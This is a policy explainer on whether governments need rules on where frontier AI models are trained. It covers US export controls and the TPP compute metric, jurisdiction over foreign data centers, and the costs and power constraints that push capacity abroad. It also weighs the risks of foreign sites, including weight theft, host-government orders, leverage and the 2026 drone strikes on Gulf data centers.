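# Where frontier AI is trained: whether governments need new rules on location

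## What is being located, and what a rule on location would govern

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models in very large data centers. The United States has more computing capacity than all other countries combined, but since 2025 companies and governments have also planned very large AI sites abroad, notably in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Export controls, foreign investment screening and the host country's own statutes, among other laws, already affect which country a company chooses. None of these laws was originally written to govern where AI models are trained, and policy researchers in Washington have started to ask whether a law on that is needed.

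### The cluster and its product

A training cluster is a data center, or part of one, in which many thousands of specialized chips work on a single computation. During a training run, each group of chips holds a copy or a slice of the model, processes its share of the training data, and calculates how the numbers inside the model should change to improve its predictions. The groups pool their results over a network, update the numbers, and move on to the next batch of data. A run repeats this cycle for weeks or months.

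That routine determines what the rest of the building needs. The network has to be extremely fast, because chips sit idle until the results of the others arrive. The power supply has to be large and steady. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip released in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network or the cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives a gigawatt as the scale of large AI data centers, which is about fourteen times as much.

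Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies that file has the model. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The cluster that produced them costs billions of dollars and stays in place. Brookings also counts chips, proprietary software and training data among a site's valuables. It adds that an H100 chip is small enough to smuggle, while the WSE-3, a single enormous processor from Cerebras, is much harder to steal.

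Running a trained model is called inference. Some inference serves customers, and because distance delays replies, companies have reason to put this capacity near their users. Other inference serves the developer's own research. Models generate material for the next round of training, write code and run experiments. Nobody outside the company is waiting for the results. The same is true of training, so a training run can take place almost anywhere with enough electricity. Brookings groups training and research inference together as the development of frontier models, and considers the strategic risks of a foreign site greatest for this work.

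These kinds of work are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because the same chips can often do all of them and an operator can switch chips between jobs without moving them. Serving customers also requires a copy of the model's weights in the cluster that runs it, so a company that trains at home but serves users from data centers abroad has still sent its most valuable file abroad. A rule that covered only training runs would not apply to that copy.

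Estimates gathered by Brookings differ on how much computing goes to training and how much to inference. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had already shifted decisively to inference. The consulting firm McKinsey expected inference to overtake training in 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear, since developers may respond to rising demand by training larger models.

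### Measuring capacity

Governments that want to regulate computing power need a unit for it. The US unit is total processing performance (TPP), and its definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula for one chip:

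TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and including it keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. In the bureau's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

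An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip some of the zeros in the data, but the definition of TPP excludes that shortcut. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s has a TPP of about 1.58 billion.

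Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a data-center chip on the control list, and one H100 has more than three times that. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access applies above a total TPP of 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That total equals roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1 percent of the cluster.

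TPP is a theoretical maximum, and real training runs fall well short of it. The formula also ignores how fast a chip can reach its memory and how fast chips can exchange results, either of which can slow a run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the policy on certain chip exports to China, partly accounts for this by setting a ceiling on memory bandwidth alongside a TPP ceiling of 21,000. TPP is an adequate measure of how much hardware is in a country but a poor guide to how that hardware is being used.

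### Seven parties to one building

A large data center abroad usually involves several companies and at least two governments. Suppose, as an invented but ordinary example, that one stands outside Oslo.

| Party | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Supplies the processors | A US company, with fabrication in Taiwan |
| Owner | Holds title to the building and equipment | A Japanese company |
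| Operator | Runs the data center | A French company |
| Tenant | Rents the computing power | A US AI developer |
| Investor | Supplies capital | An Emirati state fund |
| Host state | Governs the territory | Norway |
| Home state | Governs the company that owns or uses the site | Japan for the owner, the United States for the tenant |

Such mixtures are common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 to identify 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. A foreign government or company had some role in 537 of them, a little over two-thirds. This count is broad because it includes foreign firms that only supplied or assembled hardware. The figures for operators alone are more informative. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value,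 and 56 percent by value among the projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5 percent by value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes so little.

These shares are rough because the team used investment as a proxy for computing power, which few projects disclose, and could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects. They still show that the country a data center is in is weak evidence of the nationality of the company that runs it.

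### Three grounds for jurisdiction

The most familiar legal basis for governing a data center is territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, so Norway can tax the site outside Oslo, inspect it, or order the operator to hand over data. It can also enforce the order there, with its own police if necessary.

Nationality is the second basis. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. In the example, France can give orders to the operator and the United States to the tenant, even though the machines are in Norway. Richardson and colleagues call such a connection a "jurisdictional hook", and note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to produce data wherever it is stored. These laws can apply even to data in a local data center that the host country paid for in the hope of digital independence.

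The two grounds overlap, and international law does not always settle which prevails. Norwegian law might forbid a disclosure that American law requires. A state can also claim jurisdiction without having control. Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and any agreement between the governments. A home state can fine a company's headquarters but needs permission to send inspectors to a site abroad.

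The United States claims a third ground, through the chips themselves. Under its foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under US export regulations because of the technology that went into making it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out several versions in a table, and they share a structure:

1. The foreign maker used specified US technology or software, or a plant (or a major component of one) that is itself a product of such technology or software.
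2. The resulting product is of a specified type.
3. The product is going to a specified destination, user or use.

A "major component" means equipment essential to production, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says includes testing equipment. A chip designed by an Asian company and made in an Asian factory can thus come under US rules if the factory relied on American equipment of this kind. The destination condition hardly limits which advanced computing chips are covered, because it applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope.

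Whether a shipment subject to the regulations needs a license depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and end use, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended*. The foreign direct product rule can bring a foreign-made item under the regulations, and other rules then determine whether it needs a license. The rule does not cover a chip made entirely without the listed American inputs.

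So the United States has two claims on the Oslo site, one through the site's tenant and one through the chips, even though it doesn't own or operate any of it. Norway has a claim because the site is on Norwegian territory.

### Three things a rule could govern

The phrase "rules on where AI is trained" is used for different kinds of measures. A rule can govern where computing capacity may be located, who may use it, or what safeguards it must have.

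Current US regulations include controls based on place, on the user and on safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, has controls of the first two kinds. It requires licenses for advanced chips bound for five additional countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and it restricts large-scale computing for companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, in data centers "wherever located". The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China addresses safeguards by requiring applicants to describe how the receiving facility will screen its customers and physically protect the hardware.

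Only the first kind is strictly a location rule, meaning that what it allows depends on where the capacity is. If the law would treat the same owner, tenant, chips and guards differently in another country, the rule is about location. Actual measures often combine location with other criteria. The license requirement for the five countries exempts companies headquartered in the US, subject to reporting, so a company's nationality can override the location of the capacity. A safeguards rule that required stronger protection in some countries than in others would also be partly a location rule.

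Rules on tenants, security and location address different problems. If the worry is that a Chinese military contractor might rent a cluster in Oslo, the obvious remedy is a rule on tenants, because moving the cluster to Sweden would not stop the contractor from renting it. If the worry is that a competent thief could reach the weights, the remedy is better security, whatever country the cluster is in. A location rule adds something only when the risk depends on the country, for instance because its government could seize the site or its neighbors could bomb it.

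### When a new framework would be needed

Brookings posed the question in its current form in August 2026, in the scoping paper for a nine-month series. The paper asks whether "new governance frameworks will be necessary" for overseas frontier AI infrastructure. It considers which assets and kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than treating location as a simple choice between home and abroad. Later papers in the series are to analyze the threats, build a method for comparing them across countries and types of work, and propose policy options to governments, developers and investors.

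Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project. Google trains frontier models and operates data centers in many countries, so it has a direct interest in the answer. Brookings states that its publications represent only their authors' views, and the scoping paper recommends no particular rule, so there is little in it that a funder could have influenced. The papers that do make recommendations will deserve a closer look for such influence. The question is also about what the United States should do. Norway, in the example, would first consider jobs, electricity prices and its own independence.

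The scoping paper does not specify when a new framework would be needed. A reasonable standard is that one is needed when all three of these conditions hold: location creates a serious risk, existing powers do not cover that risk, and a workable rule would reduce it without unacceptable downsides.

The first part concerns only the danger that a foreign site adds to what the same cluster would face at home, since data centers are exposed to theft and sabotage everywhere. The second part concerns the powers that governments have, whether or not they use them. An agency that could already attach conditions to a chip license but chooses not to needs a change of policy or more staff, because it could leave a new statutory power unused too.

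A well-meant proposal can fail on the third part. Officials must be able to tell whether a site complies, and it is harder to check how a cluster is used than where it is. The drawbacks include delay, more expensive electricity and the loss of customers to non-American suppliers, and host countries will count some losses that Washington does not. Capacity banned from one host country will also go elsewhere, possibly to a country with cheaper power and weaker security.

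## Why training capacity goes abroad, and how much has gone

Little AI computing capacity has left the United States so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, 72 percent went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes for itself. The American share has been rising and reached 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

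In an older estimate, which counted known clusters instead of chip shipments, Epoch AI also put the United States' share at about three-quarters of the total in May 2025. Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

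Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has about 5 percent. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. They knew of no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

These shares reflect US export controls as well as where companies would like to build. The United States has restricted chip exports to many countries for years, which has prevented some capacity from being built abroad.

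### Where the leading developers train

The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The table gives their sizes, from Epoch AI's latest list, with two Asian sites for comparison. IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware, not counting power for cooling. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Place | Owner or operator | IT power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
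|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | DayOne | 473 | no figure |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

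The figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The top five sites by planned size are also American, led by a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction starts. It also uses a lower size threshold for sites outside the United States, so the American lead is less likely to come from overlooked foreign sites.

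Developers sometimes train in data centers they don't own. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its direct competitor SpaceXAI. A data center that can train a frontier model may also be used for other work.

Site lists cannot settle whether any developer has trained a frontier model outside its home country, because they identify owners and some users but do not show which models were trained at which sites. Developers seldom disclose where they trained a particular model. The American companies are far more likely to have trained at home, where their largest clusters are. The leading Chinese developers also have large sites at home. Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data center that contains only Chinese chips and will train its GLM models there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, which cites Bloomberg.

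The hardware for a large training run exists abroad. Nusajaya ranked fifth in the world on Epoch AI's list until Meta's Prometheus overtook it. It has more than twice the power that Stargate Abilene had at the end of 2025.

### How many chips a gigawatt holds

Companies and governments usually announce a site's size in gigawatts, while export rules are based on the number of chips or their computing power. Converting between the two requires assuming how much power each chip needs and what share of the site's electricity reaches the hardware.

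Stargate Abilene supplies the first. In December 2025 it ran an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, by the figures Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. For the second, Epoch AI assumes that a site run by a large cloud company draws, at its peak, 1.2 times the power of its computing hardware. A campus with a total supply of one gigawatt (a million kilowatts) therefore holds

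1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 2 kW per chip ≈ 417,000 chips

For other operators, Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.4, which lowers the result to about 357,000 chips. If the advertised gigawatt refers to the hardware alone, the campus holds 500,000. Press releases often omit whether the figure covers only the hardware, which can change the result by more than 100,000 chips.

A GB200 is also much more powerful than an H100. Based on the figures in the table, Abilene uses about 0.81 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so the one-gigawatt campus would have the computing power of about a million H100s. Its total processing performance would be around 16 billion, more than 1,300 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

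The same gigawatt provides far less computing power with older Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, Z.ai's new site would have the computing power of about 400,000 H100s when full, roughly two-fifths that of an American campus with the same electricity supply.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, describes an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At 2 kilowatts per chip and the lower cooling ratio, the country would need to add about 1.2 gigawatts of power supply each year to run them.

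### Power, permits and neighbors

The usual explanation for building abroad is that the United States cannot supply electricity fast enough. In late 2024 the publication Transformer reported a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only about 30. The forecast suggests that the United States could not host all of the growth, but it does not show that American developers will run out of power, because it compares global demand with one country's supply.

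Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that connecting a new power plant to the grid in the United States took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Data centers wait one to three years for a connection in the country as a whole and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Utilities are also short of large transformers, which convert electricity between the high voltages of long-distance lines and the lower ones that customers use. These now take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. The country also built fewer transmission lines, about 700 miles a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

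Permitting problems can stop a project even when power is available nearby. Transformer gives two examples from 2024. Regulators rejected a deal that would have let Amazon expand a data center with electricity from a neighboring nuclear plant, and Meta reportedly gave up on a site after someone discovered a rare species of bee nearby.

Local opposition has since become a separate constraint. Residents object to data centers' use of electricity and water, their effect on power prices and land, and the few jobs they bring. According to Brookings, by August 2026 some counties had moratoriums on new data centers in force, bills for statewide moratoriums were advancing with bipartisan support, and some governors were turning to new taxes on the centers' energy use. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures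 in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

A developer that loses a county vote can try another county or another state, such as Texas, before going abroad. Local refusals push capacity abroad only if they become so common that developers run out of good American sites. There is no sign of that through mid-2026, as the American share of new chips is rising. But chips arrive at the end of construction, so the 2026 figures reflect permits from earlier years. Any effect of the November votes would take a year or two to show.

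### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model to compare these pressures. It estimates the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years of operation. In the United States that value is about $10 billion, and the model gives the following losses:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
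| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a full site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month. Land and wages matter little, since about 80 percent of the initial investment goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost much the same everywhere. For the same reason, a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds.

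By this measure the United States ranks second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, with a difference in value of only 3.5 percent. A typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, against 22 in the Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The United States would rank first if its projects took nine months less, but would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada, if they took another year.

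The ranking leaves out projects that local opposition stopped. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy start the clock when a project already has its major permits and a confirmed source of power, and they assume a favorable place such as Texas. A county moratorium stops projects before that point, so the 24 months describe only those that got through. A 100-megawatt site is also small by current standards, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy trust the trends more than any single figure.

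Construction times support the view that the United States builds quickly. OpenAI's site in Abilene switched on its first 147 megawatts after thirteen months. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that its sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a full gigawatt, though some of these times are projections.

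Some of those projections were too optimistic. Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. Its latest hardware figures, multiplied by its cooling ratios, put Colossus 2 and New Carlisle clearly above one gigawatt and Abilene close to it. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were still below it in November.

Many developers avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. SpaceXAI's Colossus facility in Tennessee has about 460 megawatts of turbine capacity. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, on-site power can bring a site into operation a year or more earlier, and the United States leads in using it. But it costs more than grid power, and turbines are becoming scarce. Large ones now take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through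 2028. On-site generation has helped American developers open sites sooner, but it will be harder to use at the size of their next campuses.

### The pull of the Gulf

Cheap energy is the Gulf's best-known attraction. Commercial electricity in Saudi Arabia costs 30 to 50 percent less than the global average, according to a Roland Berger report cited in Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch*. But for an American company, the relevant comparison is with costs in the United States. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs for building and running a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and the United States, with energy cheaper in the United States. Electricity costs are also small, generally less than 10 percent of an American AI data center's annual revenue in the Carnegie model.

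GovAI's comparison is compatible with Carnegie's because it leaves out differences in the time to get a grid connection, which Carnegie found to be the most important factor. Together, the two studies suggest that the Emirates' advantage is speed. Officials there can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize an AI project, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that the country would drop from first place to sixth if the war with Iran delayed Emirati projects by a year and drove up insurance and shipping costs.

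GovAI suggests other reasons for American companies' interest, including subsidies, business that an investment might open up, and insurance against delays at home. Several of these reasons are financial. Gulf governments want industries that will outlast oil, and Brookings notes that their sovereign wealth funds have taken stakes in AI infrastructure at a time when several frontier developers depend on private capital. Transformer reported that by late 2024 Microsoft had a $1.5 billion investment deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that was building data centers, and Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to sites in Saudi Arabia.

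Gulf investment moves a training cluster to the Gulf only when the investor makes local construction a condition of the deal. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, for example, joined a $100 billion alliance that planned facilities in the United States as well as abroad. Money is also not the tightest constraint at present. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes an August 2026 case study of Anthropic and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

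The US government has also influenced these choices informally. Transformer reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and turned to domestic sites only after US officials objected. By May 2025 the government's position had changed, and President Trump was announcing data centers in the Gulf.

### Which work can move

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip between New York and Abu Dhabi, some 11,000 kilometers apart, takes at least 110 milliseconds. Someone talking to a voice assistant may notice that delay. It doesn't affect a training run, because the run's constant traffic stays inside the cluster.

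How much capacity could move therefore seems to depend on how computing is split between training and inference. That split is disputed, and Brookings notes that reliable figures over time are hard to find. The International Energy Agency sees a shift toward inference and attributes it to reasoning models and AI agents, which do far more computing per task than earlier chatbots.

The dispute matters less for location than it appears to, because a shift from training to inference would not by itself bring capacity closer to customers. If agents account for much of the growth in inference, much of that growth can also be served from far away. A user who gives an agent an hour's work will not notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

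### One run, several sites

A developer can also split a single training run between sites. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and pools its results with the others, as groups of chips do within a cluster. The volume of those results is a bigger obstacle than the distance between sites. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange involves about two terabytes of data. A dedicated link of 10 terabits a second carries that in 1.6 seconds, which is tolerable if each round of calculation takes, say, 30 seconds. An ordinary long-distance link of 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

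Google had overcome this for frontier models by 2023. Its technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest of them in several data centers at once, over the company's own network. For slower links, researchers let each site work alone for longer between exchanges. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips exchange results only once every 500 steps, and the model was about as good as one trained with constant exchange. In the example above, 500 steps take more than four hours, so a pause of 160 seconds would add about 1 percent to the training time.

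Those models were small, with at most 400 million weights. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. This shows that the method works across borders, but that many chips is a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster, so it does not show whether the method works as well with hundreds of thousands.

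Developers still have good reasons to concentrate their chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which suggests that scattered sites don't work as well. But splitting a training run across sites lets developers use several modest power supplies instead of one very large one, which eases the power shortage that sends them abroad. If the sites are in different countries, a limit on the size of each site will not limit the size of the run. Every site also holds a full copy of the model, so a thief needs to get into only one.

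## What a foreign site puts at risk, and how to rate it

When a company builds frontier capacity abroad, it creates five risks. Someone may steal the weights or the chips. The host government may order the company to hand something over, or it may use the site as leverage in a dispute. An enemy of either country may attack the site. The home government may lose some of its power to regulate what people do with the capacity. These risks support a location rule only to the extent that they are greater at a foreign site than at a domestic one.

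### Theft of weights and chips

To steal a model, an attacker has to copy a file. The attacker can break in over the network, recruit an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or get into the building. A two-terabyte file, the size of a model with a trillion weights, takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. A rival state that stole the weights could also wipe out years of a developer's lead.

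The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, for example through Microsoft's email systems. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place, and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. Chip smuggling is better documented, but Epoch AI's estimate for China does not show that anyone took chips out of a working frontier cluster, where the operator would soon notice missing machines.

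Researchers who spoke to Transformer in 2024 expected model weights to be much easier to steal abroad. One of them, Konstantin Pilz, said American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there. But hackers can attack a cluster over the network whichever country it is in, and a foreign site can have strict physical controls. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that she had seen robust controls at a data center in the UAE, where many sites bar Chinese nationals. American cloud companies were to operate about 80 percent of the computing power then going to the country. A foreign location therefore adds little to the danger from hackers, but more to the danger from local staff, suppliers and anyone else with physical access.

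### Security levels for weights

RAND, an American research organization, proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The levels rank a site by the strongest attacker it can probably stop. The table is based on the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | Attackers the site can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
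| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the top level, SL5, as an operation comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. The paper is a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that involves security staff from frontier developers, government and data center companies. The task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, mainly for developers that are close to automating AI research.

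Their draft cuts the whole development network off from the outside world. The computers that handle weights sit in an enclave inside a single building, and a physical limit on the outgoing connection slows any leak. A limit of one megabit a second, for instance, would stretch those 27 minutes to about six months. Larger amounts of data have to be carried out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to split a training run between distant sites.

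Current sites fall well short of SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The chips' own protections also have gaps, since memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not design these protections to withstand physical attack.

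Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice, so a foreign campus that starts construction without them may stay below SL5 for years. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and an American agency needs the host country's cooperation to investigate a foreign technician's past.

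Public standards do not yet fill the gap. NIST, the US standards agency, released a voluntary draft on AI data center security in 2026, but it leaves the perimeter, building, power, cooling and personnel to a related initiative, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Those are the parts of security most likely to vary by country. For inference, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility with one-way data links and strict partitions between systems.

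Another RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Most of that knowledge is at a developer's headquarters, so moving the cluster abroad affects the security of the insights less than that of the weights.

### Orders from the host government

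Brookings notes that host governments, including close allies, may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Unlike with theft, the company knows about such an order, but the law may forbid it from telling anyone.

The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the government of Britain, a close ally, had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple then withdrew the encryption feature from British customers. The order concerned customers' data and did not depend on a data center in Britain, because a company that does business in a country is already exposed to its law. A local data center adds machines that the police can seize and employees they can arrest. No host government is publicly known to have demanded a frontier model's weights.

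Existing law is a poor guide to this risk in some countries. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that the governments of the UAE and Saudi Arabia can override legislation overnight when they think their national interests require it.

If a developer encrypts the weights and keeps the keys in its home country, the local operator has nothing readable to hand over. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that controls the building can carry out physical attacks that commercial chips are not built to withstand. A stronger safeguard is that a government that seizes one model can expect to lose access to the next one and to future shipments of chips. That should discourage routine demands, though it might not in a crisis.

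### Leverage, and the comparison with semiconductors

A host government can also exploit a company's investment without taking anything. It can threaten to cut the power, hold up permits or raise taxes, knowing the company would need years to rebuild elsewhere. A one-gigawatt campus would lose about $2 billion for each month of shutdown, based on the revenue per megawatt in the Carnegie model. Brookings worries that host states could use this leverage to influence American decisions during a diplomatic dispute.

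There is no well-documented case of a host using an AI data center this way. So far the United States has had more leverage than hosts. In return for access to Nvidia chips, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. American leverage weakens once the chips arrive because, as Adamson said, the United States will not get them back anytime soon. But that leverage recovers as the chips age. If the record for computing power at one site keeps doubling every seven months, a cluster that matches the record when it opens will have about one thirty-fifth of the record three years later, and the host will need new chips.

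A site also gives leverage only if a company depends on it. OpenAI was expected to take 20 percent of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

People who warn about such dependence usually point to chip manufacturing. The US share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the most advanced production is now concentrated in Taiwan. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds have made the comparison in a letter, and Brookings calls it useful but imperfect. The comparison holds in one respect, since companies that each choose the best place to build can together create a dependence that none of them intended. Brookings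 adds that the United States might then have to take on new security commitments to defend the foreign sites.

The comparison fails in three respects. The US share of new AI computing power is rising. A chip factory depends on skills that its staff build up over many years, whereas an AI developer keeps most of its expertise at headquarters and can build a new data center in about two years if it can get chips and power. Finally, a factory shutdown cuts off the supply of chips, but models already trained at a cluster can keep running anywhere that has a copy after the cluster stops.

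Market share is a poor measure of dependence for AI. If the world's computing power grew tenfold while the US share fell from 75 to 50 percent, the United States would still have almost seven times as much as before. A better test is whether American developers could train their next models at home if they lost their foreign sites, and with the current distribution of capacity they could.

### The strikes of March 2026

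The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In attacks that Brookings dates to March 1, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Drones hit two in the UAE directly and struck close to the third, in Bahrain. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure in the UAE. According to The Stack, AWS named drones as the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption.

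The strikes damaged the data centers' structures and interrupted their power supply, and in some cases firefighting caused water damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages at banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region. AP described the disruption as localized and limited compared with the software failures that have caused worldwide AWS outages. AWS warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

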